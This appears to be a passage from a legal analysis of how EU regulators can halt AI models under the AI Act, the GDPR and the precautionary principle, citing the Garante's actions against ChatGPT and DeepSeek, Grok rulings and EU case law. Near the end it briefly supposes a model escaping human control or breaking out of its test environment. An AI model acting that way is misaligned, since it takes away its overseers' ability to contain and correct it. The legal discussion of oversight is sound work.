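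A developer could challenge the Commission's power to impose an interim ban on a model. The AI Act lets the Commission write detailed procedures for evaluations and fines, but doesn't mention interim bans. The Commission would probably cite *Camera Care v Commission* (1980), in which the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that the Commission's power to stop breaches of competition law included an unwritten power to order urgent temporary measures. That is a good precedent, but competition law let the Commission require companies to stop, whereas Article 93 of the AI Act lets it "request" that they act.

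The Commission's first known formal step was much milder. The AI Office sent developers requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

National authorities have to follow a longer sequence under Article 79:

1. The authority evaluates the system, with no fixed deadline.
2. If it finds a breach, it normally gives the company at least 10 working days to respond.
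3. It orders the company to fix, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most.
4. If the company doesn't take adequate action, the authority restricts or bans the system in its own country and notifies the Commission and the other member states.
5. They have three months to object. If nobody does, the ban counts as justified and the other countries must take appropriate action too.
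6. If a country objects, or the Commission thinks the ban breaks EU law, the Commission decides within six months of the notification. The European Commission's *Article 81* requires every country to follow a ban it upholds, and the first country to lift one it rejects.

For prohibited practices, the last two periods shrink to 30 and 60 days. The second and third steps can take five weeks. In an emergency the authority can skip the prior hearing and, because the Act sets no minimum deadline, give the company a day to comply. But the ban covers only one country at first, so a criminal in France could keep using a system that Italy had blocked.

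### When the company is heard

The 10 working days come from the market surveillance regulation, which lets officials act before hearing the company if the matter is too urgent to wait. They must then hear the company "as soon as possible" and promptly review the order. Every order must state its "exact grounds" and tell the company how to challenge it. The AI Act extends these rights to model developers, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* shows.

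These rules guarantee more than Commerce's June 2026 letter gave Anthropic, but they set no deadline for the later hearing. A developer facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and it can see the Commission's file only after it receives those findings. The earlier draft described in Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* allowed at least 14 days. A developer whose model the Commission has blocked by interim measure might therefore have to respond without seeing the file. It could argue that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which guarantees access to one's file, entitles it to see the main evidence sooner.

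### Data protection: the power Europe used first

European officials stopped chatbots before the AI Act existed. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets national regulators restrict or ban a company's use of personal data, temporarily or permanently. A chatbot has to process what its users type, so such an order can shut it down.

If a company has its main EU office in Ireland, for example, the Irish regulator normally leads. Another country's regulator can act alone only in exceptional and urgent circumstances, on its own territory and for up to three months. It can then ask the European Data Protection Board, which brings the regulators together, for a binding decision within two weeks. Norway's regulator, which applies the GDPR although Norway is not in the EU, used this procedure in 2023. It temporarily banned Meta from using personal data for certain targeted advertising,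 and the board had the ban extended across Europe. If a company has no office in the EU, no regulator leads and any country's regulator can act.

| Route | Who acts | What they must find | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, dangerous system | National authority or AI Office | A risk and normally a breach of the Act | No fixed end |
| AI Act, interim measure against a model | Commission | Urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach | No fixed end |
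| GDPR, ordinary power | Lead regulator, or any regulator if there is no lead | A breach of data protection law | Temporary or permanent |
| GDPR, urgency procedure | A regulator other than the lead | An urgent need to protect people's rights | Up to three months, unless the board extends it |

On March 20, 2023, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data immediately, without hearing the company first. It cited the leak and ChatGPT's inaccurate answers about people. It also said that OpenAI did not inform users, did not check their ages, and had no legal basis for training on personal data. OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT in Italy.

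On April 11 the Garante listed what OpenAI had to do by the end of the month, including publishing a privacy notice, letting people object to the use of their data for training, and asking users to confirm their age. OpenAI restored the service on April 28. Publishing the conditions made it possible to end the block quickly, but the case for urgency was mixed. OpenAI had already fixed the bug, and blocking Italian users did not affect data already used in training. Children were using the service without any age check, which was a better reason to act immediately.

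In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, saying it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period, and appealed. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. The shutdown had ended almost three years earlier, so the ruling came too late to help the Italians who had lost the service.

On January 28, 2025, the Garante asked two Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot what personal data they collected and where they stored it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On January 30 the Garante called the answer completely insufficient and ordered them to stop processing Italians' data immediately. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores, but people could still reach the website.

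The order was easier to justify than the one against OpenAI, because the Garante had first asked the companies for information and they had rejected its authority. But it was harder to enforce against companies with no European office. Berlin's regulator later tried a different approach, reporting the app to Apple and Google as illegal content.

**Grok, 2024.** X began using Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot Grok on May 7, 2024, and many users could not opt out until July. Ireland's regulator had to ask a court to suspend the practice. It applied to the Irish High Court in early August, the first time it had used a law that allows such requests when there is an urgent need to protect people's rights. On August 8, X undertook not to use the posts it had collected up to August 1. The regulator dropped the case on September 4, when X made the undertaking permanent. The case took about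 a month, but no judge decided whether the training was lawful, and the regulator opened a separate inquiry into that in April 2025.

In January 2026, users were using Grok to undress people in photos. The Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents about the chatbot and opened an investigation under the EU's law on online platforms. A private lawsuit restricted Grok sooner. Offlimits, a Dutch group that fights online sexual abuse, brought summary proceedings in Amsterdam, and on March 26 the court ordered xAI to stop Grok from making such images of people in the Netherlands without their consent. xAI faced a penalty of €100,000 for each day it disobeyed. The company said it had added safeguards, but Offlimits had got around them shortly before the hearing. Like California's freeway ban on Waymo, the order stopped one function and left the rest of the product running.

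### Asking an EU court for a suspension

A company challenges a national authority's order in that country's courts. It challenges the Commission in the General Court, the EU's lower court, normally within two months and ten days. The order stays in force unless the court's president suspends it, which requires three things:

1. **A prima facie case.** The company's arguments must be serious enough to need full examination. This is easier than showing a likely win, as American courts require.
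2. **Urgency.** The company must face serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment.
3. **The balance of interests.** The harm to the company must outweigh the harm that a suspension would do to others and the public.

The company has to satisfy all three, and it often fails on urgency. Judges normally treat lost money as reparable, partly because companies can claim damages from the EU if it seriously breaks a rule meant to protect them. A company usually has to show that it might not survive, or that it would permanently lose an important share of its market. Judges also count the resources of the group it belongs to, so a small AI laboratory with a rich parent company would struggle to show urgency.

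A company can also show irreparable harm and still lose. In 2023 Amazon persuaded the General Court's president to suspend a duty to publish details of the advertisements on its site. The Court of Justice reversed the suspension in March 2024. It accepted that publication could cause Amazon serious and irreparable harm, but gave more weight to the public interest in applying the new platform law without years of delay. A developer that wanted to keep a dangerous model online would have a weaker case, because EU judges put public health ahead of business losses.

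### Beef, antibiotics and the precautionary principle

European officials can restrict a product while scientists still disagree about the danger. On March 20, 1996, the British government announced that ten people had developed a new form of a fatal brain disease. Its scientific advisers thought the most likely cause was exposure to cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease, but they had no proof. A week later, the European Commission banned exports of British cattle and beef to any country.

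Britain argued that the Commission wanted to calm the beef market rather than protect health, and that the ban was disproportionate. The Court of Justice refused to suspend the ban in July 1996 and upheld it in *United Kingdom v Commission* (1998). The Court held that officials facing uncertainty about a health risk need not wait until "the reality and seriousness of those risks become fully apparent", which is the core of the precautionary principle. Scientists later confirmed the link, and more than 170 people in Britain died of the disease.

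*Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002) concerned a less obvious danger. Farmers fed the antibiotic virginiamycin to healthy animals to make them grow faster. In December 1998 the Council, where the member states' ministers meet, banned this use because bacteria in the animals might become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria in people. Doctors would then lose a treatment for some serious infections. The EU's expert committee had found no real immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had asked for the ban. Pfizer, the drug's only producer, pointed out that nobody had proved that resistance passed to humans in this way.

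The court's president refused to suspend the ban in 1999, and the court upheld it in a full ruling more than three years after Pfizer sued. The judges held that officials could reject the committee's conclusion if they gave scientific reasons of at least equal quality. The Council had relied on other parts of the committee's report and on newer evidence, including a study in live rats.

An American agency that had to show an "imminent" hazard might well have lost on these facts, since its own experts had found no immediate risk. Under the precautionary principle, officials need sound evidence that a serious risk may exist, and they then make a political choice about how much risk the public should bear. They don't have to show that harm is likely to come soon, or know its date or exact probability, but they should review the measure as the science improves.

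European officials could therefore act on a 1-in-1,000 annual chance that a model escapes human control, the hardest case for American law, if experiments supported the estimate. They would still have to meet the AI Act's conditions. Italy had used an EU emergency power to ban a genetically modified maize, and in *Fidenato* (2017) the Court of Justice held that precaution could not replace the evident serious risk that the law required. By the same reasoning, the Commission would have to show an apparent breach before blocking a model, even as a precaution.

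### Can precaution justify any ban?

Critics of the precautionary principle object that almost any product might be dangerous and nobody can prove it safe. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, adds in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that bans create risks too. A strict version of the principle would therefore forbid both selling a drug and withdrawing it. An AI model that finds software flaws helps both criminals and the people who defend against them, so officials could use precaution to argue for banning the model or for allowing it.

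In *Pfizer*, the court held that officials may not rely on a "purely hypothetical" risk or on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified". They need an expert assessment based on the best data available, and they cannot demand zero risk. A ban must also be proportionate, which includes weighing its costs. Ten weeks later, in *Artegodan v Commission* (2002), the same court annulled a decision to take several old slimming drugs off the market. The experts had changed how they judged whether the drugs worked, but the scientific data had not changed. The higher court dismissed the Commission's appeal on the narrower ground that the Commission had lacked the power to act.

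That answer excludes guesses but gives officials a lot of freedom once some data exist. The judges in *Pfizer* looked only for obvious errors in the Council's assessment and did not decide which scientists were right. An executive's remark that AI has a 25% chance of going badly would probably count as conjecture. Logs of a model breaking out of its test environment are data, and a court that followed *Pfizer* would probably let the Commission decide how much risk to infer from them.
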